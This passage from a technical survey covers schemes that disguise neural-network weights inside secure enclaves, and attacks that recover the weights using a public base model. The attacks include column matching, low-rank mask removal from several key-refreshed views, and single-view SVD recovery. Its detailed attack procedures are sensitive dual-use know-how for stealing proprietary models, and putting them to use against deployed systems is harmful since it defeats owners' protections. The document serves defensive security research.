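where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries and |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value. It is 0 for columns that point the same way, 1 for columns at right angles and 2 for columns that point in opposite directions. The attacker computes it for every pair:

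| | Public column 1 | Public column 2 | Public column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised column 1 | 0.985 | 1.033 | **0.002** |
| Disguised column 2 | **0.007** | 0.755 | 0.966 |
| Disguised column 3 | 0.820 | **0.008** | 0.864 |

Each disguised column has one obvious match, and the matches show that the first disguised column belongs in third place, the second in first place and the third in second.

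The attacker can then estimate the scaling numbers by assuming that fine-tuning left the column lengths roughly unchanged. The first disguised column has length 15.75 and its public partner has length 7, so the attacker multiplies the disguised column by 7/15.75 = 0.44, when the correct factor is 0.5. This gives (−1.8, 2.7, 6.2), while the secret column was (−2, 3, 7). The estimates for the other two columns are within 5% of the correct lengths. All three directions are exactly right because they come from the disguised matrix. The attacker uses the public matrix only to find each column's position and approximate length.

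For TransLinkGuard's row-shuffled matrices, the attacker compares rows instead of columns. Shuffling the rows reorders the entries within every column, which changes the columns' directions, but each row keeps its direction.

Matching is also fast. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the attacker compares each of the 4,096 disguised columns with each of the 4,096 public ones. This takes about as much arithmetic as multiplying two matrices of that size, which a modern GPU does in well under a second. The enormous number of possible column orders doesn't slow the attack, because the attacker never searches through them.

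### The argument and the measurements behind it

The attack depends on three premises:

1. Fine-tuning barely turns the columns of a weight matrix.
2. Permutation and scaling do not turn them at all.
3. The columns of the public matrix point in clearly different directions.

If all three hold, each disguised column is close in direction to exactly one public column, and the public base model identifies it.

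Wang and colleagues measured how well the first and third premises hold, using three models and four datasets. The average cosine distance between a column of the victim model and the public column it came from was 0.0006. The average distance was 0.80 to the next closest public column and 0.995 to a randomly chosen one. These distances correspond to fine-tuning turning a typical column by about 2 degrees, while the nearest wrong candidate was about 78 degrees away.

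The gap is large partly because two unrelated columns with hundreds of entries each are almost at right angles, since the positive and negative products of their matching entries nearly cancel. The attack is therefore easier on real models than in the toy example, where columns have only three entries and a wrong one can easily point in a similar direction by chance.

Wang and colleagues explain the small turn by pointing out that a fine-tuned model has to keep using what the public model has learned. They also cite research showing that fine-tuning can work with updates of very low rank, where the whole change to a matrix is built from a few vectors. But low rank alone does not guarantee a small turn, because adding one long vector to every column is a rank-one change that would turn them all a great deal. ArrowCloak, their proposed defence, similarly disguises weights by adding multiples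 of a single secret vector. The measured distances are therefore better evidence for the first premise than the argument from rank.

### Two attacks on several schemes at once

In *GroupCover*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) identify a weakness shared by the existing schemes, which they call the "fragility of randomness", and propose a defence that hides columns by mixing them. Zheng and colleagues describe the underlying finding that the cosine similarity between a model's weights before and after training stays high, which lets an attacker reverse simple linear disguises such as Soter's. Even perfectly random secret numbers add little protection if an attacker can recover them with the help of a public model.

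Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that an attacker can recover about 97% of the secret model. This figure does not measure accuracy on a task, so it does not directly show how well a stolen copy would work. They do not specify in the abstract whether they counted weights, columns or something else.

*Game of Arrows*, published in 2025, measures both how much an attacker recovers and how well the copy works. Four of its nine authors had also worked on GroupCover. Their attack, ArrowMatch, has two stages:

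1. For each disguised column, the attacker computes the cosine distance to every column of the corresponding public matrix and assigns it to the position of the closest one.
2. The attacker multiplies each column by the ratio of the public column's length to its own, assembles the columns into a complete model, and trains it briefly on less than 1% of the victim's training data. The training corrects the remaining errors in length.

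Wang and colleagues tested ArrowMatch on four models. ViT-Base classified images from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food101, a set of food photographs. The language models BERT-Base and GPT2-Base each performed four standard text classification tasks, and GPT2-XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, performed one of them. This made twelve cases for each of five schemes, the four described above and Tempo, which both scales and shuffles weights. For comparison, they also ran the simpler attack from earlier papers, in which the attacker starts training directly from the disguised weights. The table shows the average ratio to black-box accuracy.

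| Scheme | Training on the disguised weights | ArrowMatch |
|---|---|---|
| Soter | 0.62 | 1.68 |
| TSQP | 0.62 | 1.64 |
| TransLinkGuard | 0.68 | 1.68 |
| Tempo | 0.62 | 1.68 |
| ShadowNet | 0.65 | 1.67 |

The white-box ratio was 1.70, and ArrowMatch averaged 1.67 across the five schemes, so the attacker gained about 96% of the advantage that unprotected weights would have given. The simpler attack averaged 0.64, which is worse than ignoring the disguised weights and starting from the public model. Someone who tested only the simpler attack would have concluded that all the schemes were safe.

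The first stage put at least 99.98% of columns in the right place for ViT-Base and 100% for BERT-Base and GPT2-Base. After the second stage, the column lengths also agreed with the victim's to better than 98%. These figures are consistent with the measured distances, since each column's correct partner was much closer than any other column.

On the text tasks, the copies usually came within two percentage points of white-box accuracy, but they fell further short of it on Food101. There, the white-box attacker reached 91.49%, while the attacks on the five schemes reached between 81.83% and 85.56%. None of these attacks meets the five-point rule for a successful theft, but all are far above the black-box accuracy of 36.25%.

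Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with victim models fine-tuned by LoRA, using thin matrices of rank 16. They fine-tuned the image model on CIFAR-100, and BERT-Base and GPT2-Base on film reviews. The ratios were between 1.66 and 1.70, compared with a white-box ratio of 1.75. A company that uses LoRA could avoid the problem by keeping the thin matrices in the enclave, as TEESlice does for language models, instead of disguising the combined weights.

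Later papers also criticise lightweight schemes. Xiong, Sun and colleagues report in *LoRO* a statistical weakness in existing protection methods and use it to steal models. Wang, Guan and colleagues conclude in *SLIM* that existing schemes with efficient inference are insecure and that those with security guarantees are slow.

### When scaling appears to turn a column

The second premise is a mathematical fact for ordinary arithmetic, except when a column is multiplied by a negative number. That reverses the column, so its distance from its public partner becomes nearly 2 instead of nearly 0. The attacker can allow for this by looking for distances close to either value.

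ShadowNet is a less obvious case because it does not use ordinary arithmetic. It converts weights to integers and computes modulo the prime p = 2²⁴ − 3, so results wrap around when they reach p, as hours do on a clock. Multiplying a column by a large secret number wraps its entries around many times, so they look random and the column no longer points in its old direction in the ordinary sense. Wang and colleagues' formula for ShadowNet leaves out the wrapping.

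Wrapping would probably not protect ShadowNet's weights, because there are only about 16.8 million possible multipliers and the attacker can recognise the right one. ShadowNet multiplies each weight by 256 and rounds it, so a weight between −1 and 1 becomes an integer between −256 and 256. A wrong multiplier leaves the entries scattered over the whole range up to p, so the attacker can try multipliers until all the entries become small again, then compare directions as before.

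The masks make the search longer but still feasible. In a layer with 76 shuffled filters, the attacker can subtract each of the other 75 filters from every filter as a possible mask, which gives 5,700 pairs. Trying every multiplier on each pair gives about 96 billion possibilities. The first one or two entries rule out nearly all of them, so an ordinary GPU could complete the search. A larger prime would make this search impractical, but an attacker might still exploit the multiplier shared by all the entries of a column.

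### Training the columns away from the public model

TSQP trains the victim model to differ from its public base, which is meant to make the first premise false. Its ratio of 1.64 was the lowest of the five schemes, but only slightly. The largest effect was for GPT2-Base on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, where the attack reached 73.29%, compared with about 80% to 81% for the other schemes.

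Wang and colleagues explain that the extra training term has to stay weak, because the model loses accuracy if it moves too far from the public weights. If the nearest wrong public column is about 78 degrees away, a column would have to turn by at least 38 degrees or so before the wrong one could be closest, whereas the measured turn from ordinary fine-tuning was about 2 degrees. The necessary turn would usually be larger still, because a column that turns in an arbitrary direction does not move towards any particular wrong candidate.

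Wang and colleagues trained the TSQP models themselves and searched for the settings that gave the best protection at the required accuracy, though TSQP's developers might have found better ones. But even with more dissimilarity from the public model, TSQP does not shuffle the columns, so the integers on the GPU are the working model except for the missing scales. The attacker doesn't need to recover the weights that the model would have had without the special training. If each matrix has one secret scale, a model with 100 matrices has only 100 unknown numbers, and a little training data could be enough to find them even if the public model gives no hint of their values.

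More extensive training might by itself turn columns further. In the experiments, the language models trained for three passes over the data and the image model for ten, which is typical for adapting a model to one task. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters. A company that continues training a public model on a very large private collection of text could end up with larger angles. The gap between 2 and 38 degrees is wide, but these experiments do not show how much such training would narrow it.

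### Models with no public base

If a company trains a model from scratch and publishes nothing similar, the attacker has no public columns to compare with the disguised ones, even though the disguised columns still point in their original directions. A public model of the same shape does not help, because separately trained networks do not put the same features in the same places. An earlier version of the company's own model would help if the company had released it or someone had leaked it.

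Wang and colleagues did not test whether lightweight obfuscation is enough in this situation, but the answer probably depends on the scheme. Soter and TSQP would remain weak because they leave every column in its place and hide only one number per matrix. However, Soter keeps a random fifth of its layers in the enclave, and an attacker without a public model would have no good substitute for them.

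A secret permutation would be harder to undo. In TransLinkGuard, an attacker would have to work out a new order of the features for each layer. The argument that there are n! possible orders would then apply again, but it rules out only blind guessing. An attacker might still find the order by comparing parts of the disguised model, because several matrices within a layer share the same order, and features that are unusually large in one layer may also be large in the next.

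## Low-rank masks, and what repeated key changes reveal

Shuffling and scaling fail because every column keeps its direction, so a better mask has to change those directions. A dense mask of random numbers would do that, but removing it takes too much arithmetic for an enclave. A low-rank mask also changes every weight, but it takes less arithmetic to remove because the enclave builds it from only a few secret vectors. Two schemes from 2025, ArrowCloak and LoRO, use low-rank masks, and both kept attackers close to black-box accuracy in their developers' tests. In August and September 2026, two other research groups published attacks that remove the masks.

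### A mask built from a few vectors

Let A and B be secret matrices with n rows and r columns each, where r is much smaller than n. The enclave releases

W' = W + ABᵀ.

Each column of the mask ABᵀ is a different combination of the r columns of A, so the mask can change every entry of W. The GPU returns XW + XABᵀ, and the enclave has to subtract the second term. It never needs to multiply X by the full mask, because it can group the factors differently:

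XW = XW' − (XA)Bᵀ.

XA has only r numbers per token, so the two thin products take 2nr multiplications per token, compared with n² for the layer. With n = 768 and r = 2, the enclave does 3,072 multiplications instead of about 590,000.

Low-rank masks also save memory. Xiong and colleagues, who developed LoRO, point out that dense masks for a 7-billion-parameter model could occupy several gigabytes, far more than the enclave on a typical user device can hold. A rank-2 mask for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix can be stored as about 16,000 secret numbers instead of 16.8 million.

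The savings shrink as the rank grows, so designers have a reason to keep the rank very low. Zhou and colleagues timed the recovery step for one 768 × 768 layer and a 768-token text at 3.05 milliseconds for rank 1, 5.93 for rank 2 and 9.51 for rank 4.

### ArrowCloak

Wang and colleagues designed ArrowCloak to stop their own attack, ArrowMatch, which identifies columns by their directions. It combines scaling and shuffling with a mask of rank 1:

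1. Choose secret numbers k₁ to kₙ and combine all the columns of W into one vector, v = k₁w₁ + … + kₙwₙ.
2. Multiply each column by its own secret number pᵢ and add its own secret multiple qᵢ of v, which gives w'ᵢ = pᵢwᵢ + qᵢv.
3. Shuffle the columns.

When the GPU multiplies the input by a disguised column, it gets

Xw'ᵢ = pᵢXwᵢ + qᵢXv.

The enclave knows pᵢ, qᵢ and v, so it can solve for the correct output:

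Xwᵢ = (Xw'ᵢ − qᵢXv) / pᵢ.

Xv is the same for every column, so the enclave computes it once per layer, with n multiplications per token. It then does one multiplication, one subtraction and one division for each number in the output, and puts the columns back in order.

The victim matrix from the earlier example has the columns (8, 2, 2), (1, 7, −2) and (−2, 3, 7). With k = (1, 2, 1), the secret vector v is (8, 19, 5). If the enclave scales the columns by the same numbers as before, adds 2v, v and 3v to them in that order, and then applies the same shuffle, the GPU receives (20, 63, 29), (20, 39, 11) and (11, 40, −1).

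For the input X = (1, 2, 1), the GPU returns (175, 109, 90). The enclave computes Xv = 51 and subtracts 3, 2 and 1 times this number from the respective entries, which leaves (22, 7, 39). The GPU returned these same numbers without the mask, and dividing and reordering them as before gives the correct output (14, 13, 11).

Comparing directions no longer works. All three disguised columns are now closest to the second public column, at cosine distances of 0.325, 0.251 and 0.078, but only the third disguised column corresponds to it.

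The mask had the same effect on the three real models that Wang and colleagues measured. Earlier schemes left an average cosine distance of at most 0.0013 between a disguised column and its public counterpart. ArrowCloak raised it to about 0.90, compared with about 1.00 for a randomly chosen column.

Across the same twelve cases, ArrowMatch averaged 1.10 times black-box accuracy against ArrowCloak, compared with 1.64 to 1.68 times against the older schemes. For models fine-tuned with LoRA, the ratio was 1.01. Individual ratios across the twelve cases ranged from 0.90 to 1.33. On CIFAR-10, the surrogate reached 68.53% accuracy, compared with 51.92% for a black-box attacker, so the disguised weights may still have helped the attacker in a few cases.

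ArrowMatch compares the disguised columns directly with the public ones and has no step for finding v, so the experiment shows only that ArrowCloak stops the attack it was designed to stop. Wang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that relates recovering the weights to a hard problem in cryptography.

### LoRO

Xiong and colleagues also began by attacking earlier schemes. Their attack, Model Stealing with Prior, uses the public base model and a small dataset, and treats each kind of disguise differently:

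- For shuffled columns, the attacker compares outputs of the disguised and public layers. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the best overall matching in which every column has exactly one partner.
- For scaled weights, the attacker compares how widely the disguised and public weights spread around their averages. Multiplying weights by μ multiplies their variance by μ², so the ratio of the variances gives an estimate of μ.
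- For masks that change only some of the weights, the attacker uses gradients, which measure how strongly each weight affects the model's errors, to find the suspicious weights, and retrains only those.

The attacker then fine-tunes the partly recovered model. Against existing schemes, the resulting surrogates reached at least 3.37 times black-box accuracy. This figure cannot be compared with ArrowMatch's 1.67, which comes from different experiments with their own black-box baseline.

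LoRO adds a low-rank mask to each weight matrix and, according to Zhou and colleagues, does not shuffle or scale the columns. Xiong and colleagues found that storing a separate mask for every layer would still take gigabytes of secure memory, so LoRO builds all the masks from a few shared factors, which reduces the requirement to tens of megabytes. Sharing factors may also help an attacker, since working out the factors behind one layer's mask would probably reveal something about the others.

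In the developers' tests, surrogates reached only 0.94 times black-box accuracy against LoRO. The attack has a step for each of the three older disguises, but Xiong and colleagues describe no step for finding a few shared vectors behind a dense mask. As with ArrowCloak, the low ratio is little evidence of how well the mask would resist an attacker who knows how it works.

### A common form for the earlier schemes

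Zhou and colleagues asked whether combining existing disguises could give more protection. They reduced seven schemes to four operations: sparse masks, low-rank masks, shuffling and scaling. They also recorded whether each scheme keeps one disguise for a matrix or changes it over time.

| Scheme | Operations on the weight matrix | Keys |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Sparse mask | Fixed |
| Magnitude | Sparse mask | Fixed |
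| TransLinkGuard | Shuffling | Fixed |
| TSQP | Scaling | Fixed |
| Soter | Scaling | Refreshed |
| LoRO | Low-rank mask | Refreshed |
| ArrowCloak | Low-rank mask, scaling, shuffling | Refreshed |

They then proved that any short sequence of these operations, in any order and with repetitions, has the same effect as a single disguise of the form

W' = (W + S + L)DΠ,

where S is a sparse mask, L is a low-rank mask, D scales the columns and Π shuffles them. The proof rewrites the sequence step by step with a few rules:

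1. Two scalings in a row amount to one scaling, and two shuffles to one shuffle.
2. Shuffling columns and then scaling them gives the same result as scaling them first, with the scaling numbers suitably rearranged, and then shuffling.
3. Scaling or shuffling a masked matrix does the same to the weights and the mask separately. A low-rank mask stays low-rank, and a sparse mask still changes equally few entries.
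4. Two low-rank masks add up to one whose rank is at most the sum of their ranks. Two sparse masks likewise add up to one that changes at most as many entries as both together.

The third rule separates the masks from the weights. The first two then collect all the scalings and shuffles into one DΠ, and the fourth merges the masks. This leaves WDΠ plus one sparse and one low-rank mask. Applying the inverse of DΠ to the masks moves them inside the brackets. For ArrowCloak, with the multiples qᵢ written as a row qᵀ, the rewriting takes one line:

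(WD + vqᵀ)Π = (W + vqᵀD⁻¹)DΠ.

This algebraic result means that stacking more of the same operations only changes the values of S, L, D and Π, so an attack that works on the general form works on every combination. It does not establish whether that form is secure.

The proof covers only what a scheme does to a matrix, not other protections such as the layers that Soter keeps inside the enclave or TSQP's special training. It also assumes that a scheme shuffles and scales only the columns of the matrix or only the rows. GroupCover falls outside the proof because it mixes columns together.

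### How several views reveal the mask

Collapse, Zhou and colleagues' attack on the common form, exploits the fact that a low-rank mask can shift columns in only a few directions. A column with 768 entries is a vector in 768 dimensions. What a rank-2 mask adds to any column lies in the same two dimensions, so the other 766 contain none of that mask. In those 766 dimensions, scaling and shuffling do not change the columns' directions, and a sparse mask alters too few entries to change them much.

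In the three-column example, the mask occupies one dimension out of three, the direction of v = (8, 19, 5). An attacker who knew this direction could remove it from the disguised and public columns alike, by subtracting from each column the part that lies along v. The cosine distances then reveal the right partners again:

| | Public column 1 | Public column 2 | Public column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
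| Disguised column 1 | 1.297 | 1.682 | **0.002** |
| Disguised column 2 | **0.000** | 1.475 | 1.384 |
| Disguised column 3 | 1.572 | **0.004** | 1.558 |

The attacker can find the masked directions by comparing several obfuscated versions of the same matrix. Each key refresh changes the low-rank mask, the scaling factors and the shuffle, but not the underlying weights. Collapse exploits this in three stages.

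To align two views, the attacker first has to work out which of their columns come from the same original column. The attacker can test this by computing the rank of a set of columns, which is the number of independent directions among them. Suppose the masks have rank 2 and the attacker takes 32 columns from each view. If both sets come from the same 32 original columns, all 64 disguised columns are combinations of 32 weight columns and four mask vectors, two from each view, so the rank is 36. If only 31 originals are shared, the rank is 37, and so on. Scaling the columns doesn't change the rank.

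The attacker starts with two random sets of columns and swaps columns in one of them, keeping each swap that increases the overlap, until the sets match completely. For BERT-Base, about 94% of random pairs of 80-column sets overlap enough for this search to start. The attacker then removes one column from each set at a time to find which columns match, and adds the remaining columns one by one to extend the matching to the whole matrix. The number of rank tests grows only as n².

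To remove the low-rank masks, the attacker takes a few columns from each of two aligned views and finds the space they span. This space contains the underlying weight columns and the mask vectors of both views. A second group of columns spans a space with different weight columns but the same mask vectors. The two spaces share only the mask vectors, so their intersection gives the four masked dimensions.

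The attacker still doesn't know the original columns' components in those four dimensions. To find them, the attacker repeats the calculation with two further views, whose masks almost certainly lie in four other dimensions. Each pair of views is then unmasked in the dimensions where the other is masked. For each column, the attacker compares one view from each pair and solves 768 equations for nine unknowns: four for each pair's mask dimensions and one for the difference in scale. Subtracting the low-rank mask recovers the original column except for its scale and position, and leaves any sparse mask in place.

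The attacker then uses the public base model to reorder and rescale the columns with ArrowMatch's method. Entries that differ unusually from their public values probably belong to the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with those values. The usual brief fine-tuning completes the surrogate.

### What Collapse recovered

Zhou and colleagues attacked NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, ArrowCloak and a scheme that combines all four operations. They applied each scheme to BERT-Base, ViT-Base and the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, an open language model. Each of the three language models performed three text classification tasks, and ViT-Base classified pictures from CIFAR-100, making ten cases per scheme.

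| Scheme | Average accuracy of the surrogate | Ratio to black-box accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | 90.54% | 1.45 |
| LoRO | 90.63% | 1.45 |
| TSQP | 90.53% | 1.45 |
| TransLinkGuard | 90.59% | 1.45 |
| ArrowCloak | 90.33% | 1.45 |
| All four operations | 89.97% | 1.44 |
| No protection (white-box baseline) | 91.11% | 1.46 |
| Whole model in the enclave (black-box baseline) | 62.51% | 1.00 |

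In each of the 60 attacks, the surrogate came within three percentage points of white-box accuracy. Attackers who trained directly on the disguised weights reached only 0.63 to 0.66 times black-box accuracy, so the schemes would again have looked safe in a test that used only this simpler attack.

Zhou and colleagues also checked each stage of the attack separately for BERT-Base on one task, with all four operations in place. The attack aligned 100% of the columns between views, reconstructed the low-rank masks with 99.97% similarity, and identified over 99% of the entries that the sparse mask had changed. The surrogate's accuracy therefore came from the recovered weights and not only from the final fine-tuning.

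The main results come from a single random seed, so differences of about a percentage point between schemes may be due to chance, but the gap of about 28 points to the black-box baseline is far too large to be. How well the attack would work on larger models or other kinds of task is less certain, since the largest model tested had 1.5 billion parameters and all the tasks were classification. Wider matrices alone should not make the attack harder, because a mask of the same rank covers a smaller share of their dimensions, though the alignment takes longer.

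### Why refreshing the keys can weaken the protection

Designers refresh keys so that an attacker cannot keep collecting information about the same secrets. Soter refreshes its blinding coins, and Wang and colleagues recommend refreshing ArrowCloak's keys. But unlike an old password, which is useless once changed, an old view of a disguised weight matrix still contains information about the same weights after the key changes, and the device's owner can keep a copy of every view.

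Changing keys more often can make a model easier to steal, as Zhou and colleagues observe. Collapse needs four views to remove a low-rank mask completely. If the enclave changes its keys after every few queries, the owner has four views almost immediately. If it changes them weekly, the owner has to wait three weeks, which is little protection for a model that stays in use for months.

The enclave could also refresh the sparse mask, which stayed the same in the experiments. Zhou and colleagues describe how an attacker could adapt by repeating each rank test on small random selections of rows. Selections without masked entries give the usual rank, while the others usually give a higher one, so the attacker can locate the masked entries from the higher ranks over many tests. They argue that the attack would still succeed but report no experiment with it.

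With only two views, the attacker could still find the four dimensions that contain both masks and recover the other 764. Filling in the last four from the public base model would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. The rank test needs at least two views, so a company that never changed its keys would be safe from Collapse's method of removing low-rank masks. Fixed keys do not help schemes without such masks, because ArrowMatch already defeats shuffling and scaling with one view.

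### Removing ArrowCloak's mask from a single view

Fixed keys would not protect ArrowCloak either. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which appeared a month before Collapse, presents ArrowRevelio, an attack that needs one view and the public base model. The attacker doesn't have to query the victim model or collect training data.

The attack works because ArrowCloak's mask is very large. The vector v is the sum of hundreds of weight columns, and the enclave adds a multiple of it to every column. The disguised columns therefore differ from one another mostly along v. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition finds the direction in which the columns of a matrix vary most. ArrowRevelio uses it as follows:

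1. Subtract the average column from all the disguised columns and find the direction of greatest variation, which is almost exactly the direction of v.
2. Remove this direction from the disguised and public columns.
3. Match the columns by direction, using the Hungarian algorithm so that every column has exactly one partner.
4. For each pair, find the scale and the multiple of the mask direction that best turn the public column into the disguised one. Subtract the mask from the disguised column and divide by the scale.

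The last step uses the public column only to estimate two numbers, so the result still contains the changes that fine-tuning made to the column. Those changes are what the company wants to protect.

Liu and colleagues measured the error in the estimated direction for three models, and it never exceeded 0.032 degrees. Across six combinations of model and task, the attack put 99.92% to 100% of the columns in the right place. The table shows the accuracy of the three classification models, without fine-tuning of the recovered copies.

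| Model and task | Victim model | Recovered model | Same answer as the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, film reviews | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, film reviews | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

The attack on BERT-Base took about 12 seconds. The attack also recovered a model that outlines polyps in medical images, with 98.35% agreement between the outputs of the original and recovered models. The evidence is weaker for two image generators, whose recovered versions produced images with the same main subjects as the originals but visible differences in the details.

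ArrowRevelio needs the right public model. When Liu and colleagues used a separately trained GPT-2 of the same shape, they matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the recovered model's accuracy fell to 51.83%, about the same as guessing. But the first two stages of Collapse do not use a public model. So a company that trained its model from scratch would have a particular reason not to refresh its keys, since four views would be enough to remove the low-rank masks and leave only scaling and shuffling.

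Liu and colleagues did not test LoRO, but it may be even easier to attack with one view. If LoRO leaves every column in its place, the attacker can subtract the public matrix from the disguised one, leaving the low-rank mask plus the changes from fine-tuning. These changes are small, so the mask should stand out unless it is small too.

### Smaller masks and higher ranks

The single-view attack becomes unreliable if the mask does not stand out from the weights. A designer could make the mask smaller, but not by much, because it has to be roughly as long as a column to hide that column's direction. Suppose the original columns of a 768 × 768 matrix spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, and the enclave adds to each column a vector of about the same length as the column, always along the same line. The total squared length of the masks along that line is then about 768 times that of the weights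 along an average dimension. Real weights are less evenly spread, which would make the mask somewhat harder to find.

Another option is to raise the mask's rank. Liu and colleagues extended ArrowCloak to higher ranks and again attacked BERT-Base on film reviews with a single view. They also calculated how much work the enclave does to remove the mask, compared with running all the protected layers itself.

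| Rank of the mask | Columns matched | Same answer as the victim | Enclave's work, relative to running the layers itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

The attacker always identified the rank from the disguised weights and still matched nearly all the columns. But with only one view, the attacker cannot separate mask from weight in the masked dimensions, so a higher rank hides more of each column. At rank 512, the recovered model agreed with the victim no more often than a coin toss would, but the enclave had to do as much arithmetic as running the layers itself would take.

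Ranks between these extremes give partial protection with substantial overhead, and key refreshes could undo that protection. An attacker with several views could match each one to the public model, as ArrowRevelio does, then use Collapse's second stage to separate the masks from the weights. Under Zhou and colleagues' conditions for this stage, four views should be enough for masks up to rank 128 in 768 dimensions. Neither group tested this combination.

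## Covering: mixing weights so that they hide one another

A low-rank mask uses the same few secret vectors for every column of a matrix, and an attacker can find those vectors. Covering instead mixes the columns together, so that each column the GPU receives is a secret combination of several original columns. GroupCover applied this idea to groups of columns in 2024, but it requires more computation than shuffling or scaling. Two designs from 2026, ConvShatter for image networks and an extended scheme from the researchers who developed Collapse, need less work in the enclave.

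### How covering differs from other disguises

Shuffling and scaling turn an original column into a multiple of itself somewhere else in the matrix. An added mask turns it into the original plus a secret vector. Covering releases columns of the form

w' = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_g w_g,

where g is the number of columns that hide one another and each released column has its own secret coefficients. If every released column had only one nonzero coefficient, this would just be shuffling and scaling.

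ArrowCloak is a borderline case. Its secret vector v is a combination of all the columns, so each released column contains some of every original. Liu and colleagues write the scheme as

W' = W(D + kqᵀ)Π,

where kqᵀ is the part that mixes columns. But the mixture always has the same proportions, given by k, so an attacker who removes the single direction v removes the whole mixture. When each column has independent coefficients, there is no such direction.

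The victim matrix from the earlier examples has the columns w₁ = (8, 2, 2), w₂ = (1, 7, −2) and w₃ = (−2, 3, 7). Suppose the enclave releases w₁ + w₂, w₂ + w₃ and w₁ + w₂ + w₃, which are (9, 9, 0), (−1, 10, 5) and (7, 12, 7). For the input X = (1, 2, 1), the GPU returns (27, 24, 38). The enclave then recovers the three correct outputs:

- 38 − 24 = 14
- 27 + 24 − 38 = 13
- 38 − 27 = 11

An attacker who compares the released columns with the public ones finds these cosine distances:

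| | Public column 1 | Public column 2 | Public column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disguised column 1 | 0.234 | 0.264 | 0.899 |
| Disguised column 2 | 0.871 | 0.374 | 0.211 |
| Disguised column 3 | 0.365 | 0.414 | 0.412 |

When the columns were only shuffled and scaled, each column's partner was at most 0.008 away. With covering, the smallest distance is 0.211, and no released column has a single correct partner.

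### GroupCover

GroupCover, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, has four steps, which Wang and colleagues later summarised in *Game of Arrows*:

1. Cluster the n columns of W into k groups of n/k columns each, W₁ to Wₖ.
2. Multiply each group by its own secret invertible matrix Aᵢ, which has n/k rows and n/k columns.
3. Shuffle the columns of all the groups together and release them:

   W' = [W₁A₁, W₂A₂, …, WₖAₖ]Π

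4. When the GPU returns XW', put the columns of the result back into their groups and multiply each group by the inverse of its secret matrix:

   (XWᵢAᵢ)Aᵢ⁻¹ = XWᵢ

In an image network, the filters, also called convolution kernels, take the place of columns.

Each secret matrix must be invertible so that the enclave can separate the columns again. Nearly every random matrix is invertible, but some are so close to non-invertible that recovering the columns would magnify rounding errors. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report a negligible loss of accuracy.

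### What larger groups buy and cost

The enclave recovers each number in a layer's output by combining g numbers from the GPU, where g = n/k is the group size. With 768 columns in 24 groups of 32, this takes 768 × 32 = 24,576 multiplications per token. That is 32 times the 768 needed to undo column scaling, but 1/24 of the 589,824 needed to compute the whole layer. A low-rank mask of rank 16 would take the same number of multiplications as the groups.

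The secret matrices contain 24,576 numbers in total, or about 98 kB at 32 bits each. Preparing a new view takes longer, because mixing the weights again requires 32 multiplications for each of the 589,824 weights. That is as much arithmetic as running the layer on 32 tokens.

The table shows how the overheads change with group size. Its last column gives the cosine distance between a released weight column and each original column mixed into it, assuming the originals have equal norms, are orthogonal to one another and are mixed in equal amounts.

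| Columns per group | Enclave's multiplications per token | Share of the layer's own work | Distance to each original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (scaling only) | 768 | 0.1% | 0 |
| 2 | 1,536 | 0.3% | 0.29 |
| 8 | 6,144 | 1.0% | 0.65 |
| 32 | 24,576 | 4.2% | 0.82 |
| 128 | 98,304 | 17% | 0.91 |
| 768 | 589,824 | 100% | 0.96 |

In the models that Wang and colleagues measured, the closest wrong public column was 0.80 away on average. The two originals in a pair would therefore still stand out, but those in a group of 32 would be no closer than some unrelated columns. GroupCover's clusters are not random sets of columns, so the real distances would differ somewhat. Still, ArrowMatch looks for one close partner per column, so groups this large leave it little information to use.

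Wang and colleagues rate GroupCover's workload in the enclave as high because they treat the number of groups, k, as a small constant, which makes the work grow with n². A company could instead keep each group at 32 columns as its models grow. For a matrix with 4,096 columns, recovery would then take only 0.8% as much computation as the layer itself, although groups that are smaller relative to the matrix may protect it less.

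### How GroupCover did in tests

Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that GroupCover's security was comparable to black-box protection and over three times better than that of existing schemes. This ratio, like others of its kind, depends on the black-box baseline in the experiment.

Zheng and colleagues tested GroupCover independently when they developed ConvShatter. They attacked four image networks (AlexNet, ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and VGG-16) on datasets of small images. Their attacker first tried to undo the covering with methods from the GroupCover paper, then trained a copy on the victim model's outputs. The attacker had up to 10% of the training data, ten times the usual amount. The table gives the average ratios and how much the attacker gained over black-box access, as a share of the gain from an unprotected model.

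| Scheme | Ratio to black-box accuracy | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 2.60 | 100% |
| Magnitude | 2.44 | 90% |
| Soter | 2.25 | 78% |
| ShadowNet | 1.95 | 59% |
| GroupCover | 1.14 | 9% |

These figures are provisional because the preprint is unfinished. The abstract's claim of 16% less overhead than comparable schemes is followed by a note to "replace with the concrete value or percentage". An editing note in Chinese also interrupts the security results. One table lists GroupCover's security as low, which is inconsistent with the ratio of 1.14.

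The attack may also have been fairly weak. Against ShadowNet, it gained 59% of the possible advantage, whereas ArrowMatch gained about 96% in Wang and colleagues' tests on other models. GroupCover's low ratio is good evidence that GroupCover stops attacks on shuffling, scaling and partial protection, but weaker evidence that it would stop an attacker who expects the columns to be mixed.

### Finding the groups

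Such an attacker might start by working out the groups. Zhou and colleagues point out that GroupCover groups columns by the distances between them, not at random. Fine-tuning barely changes the columns, so clustering the public model's columns by the same rule should give nearly the same groups.

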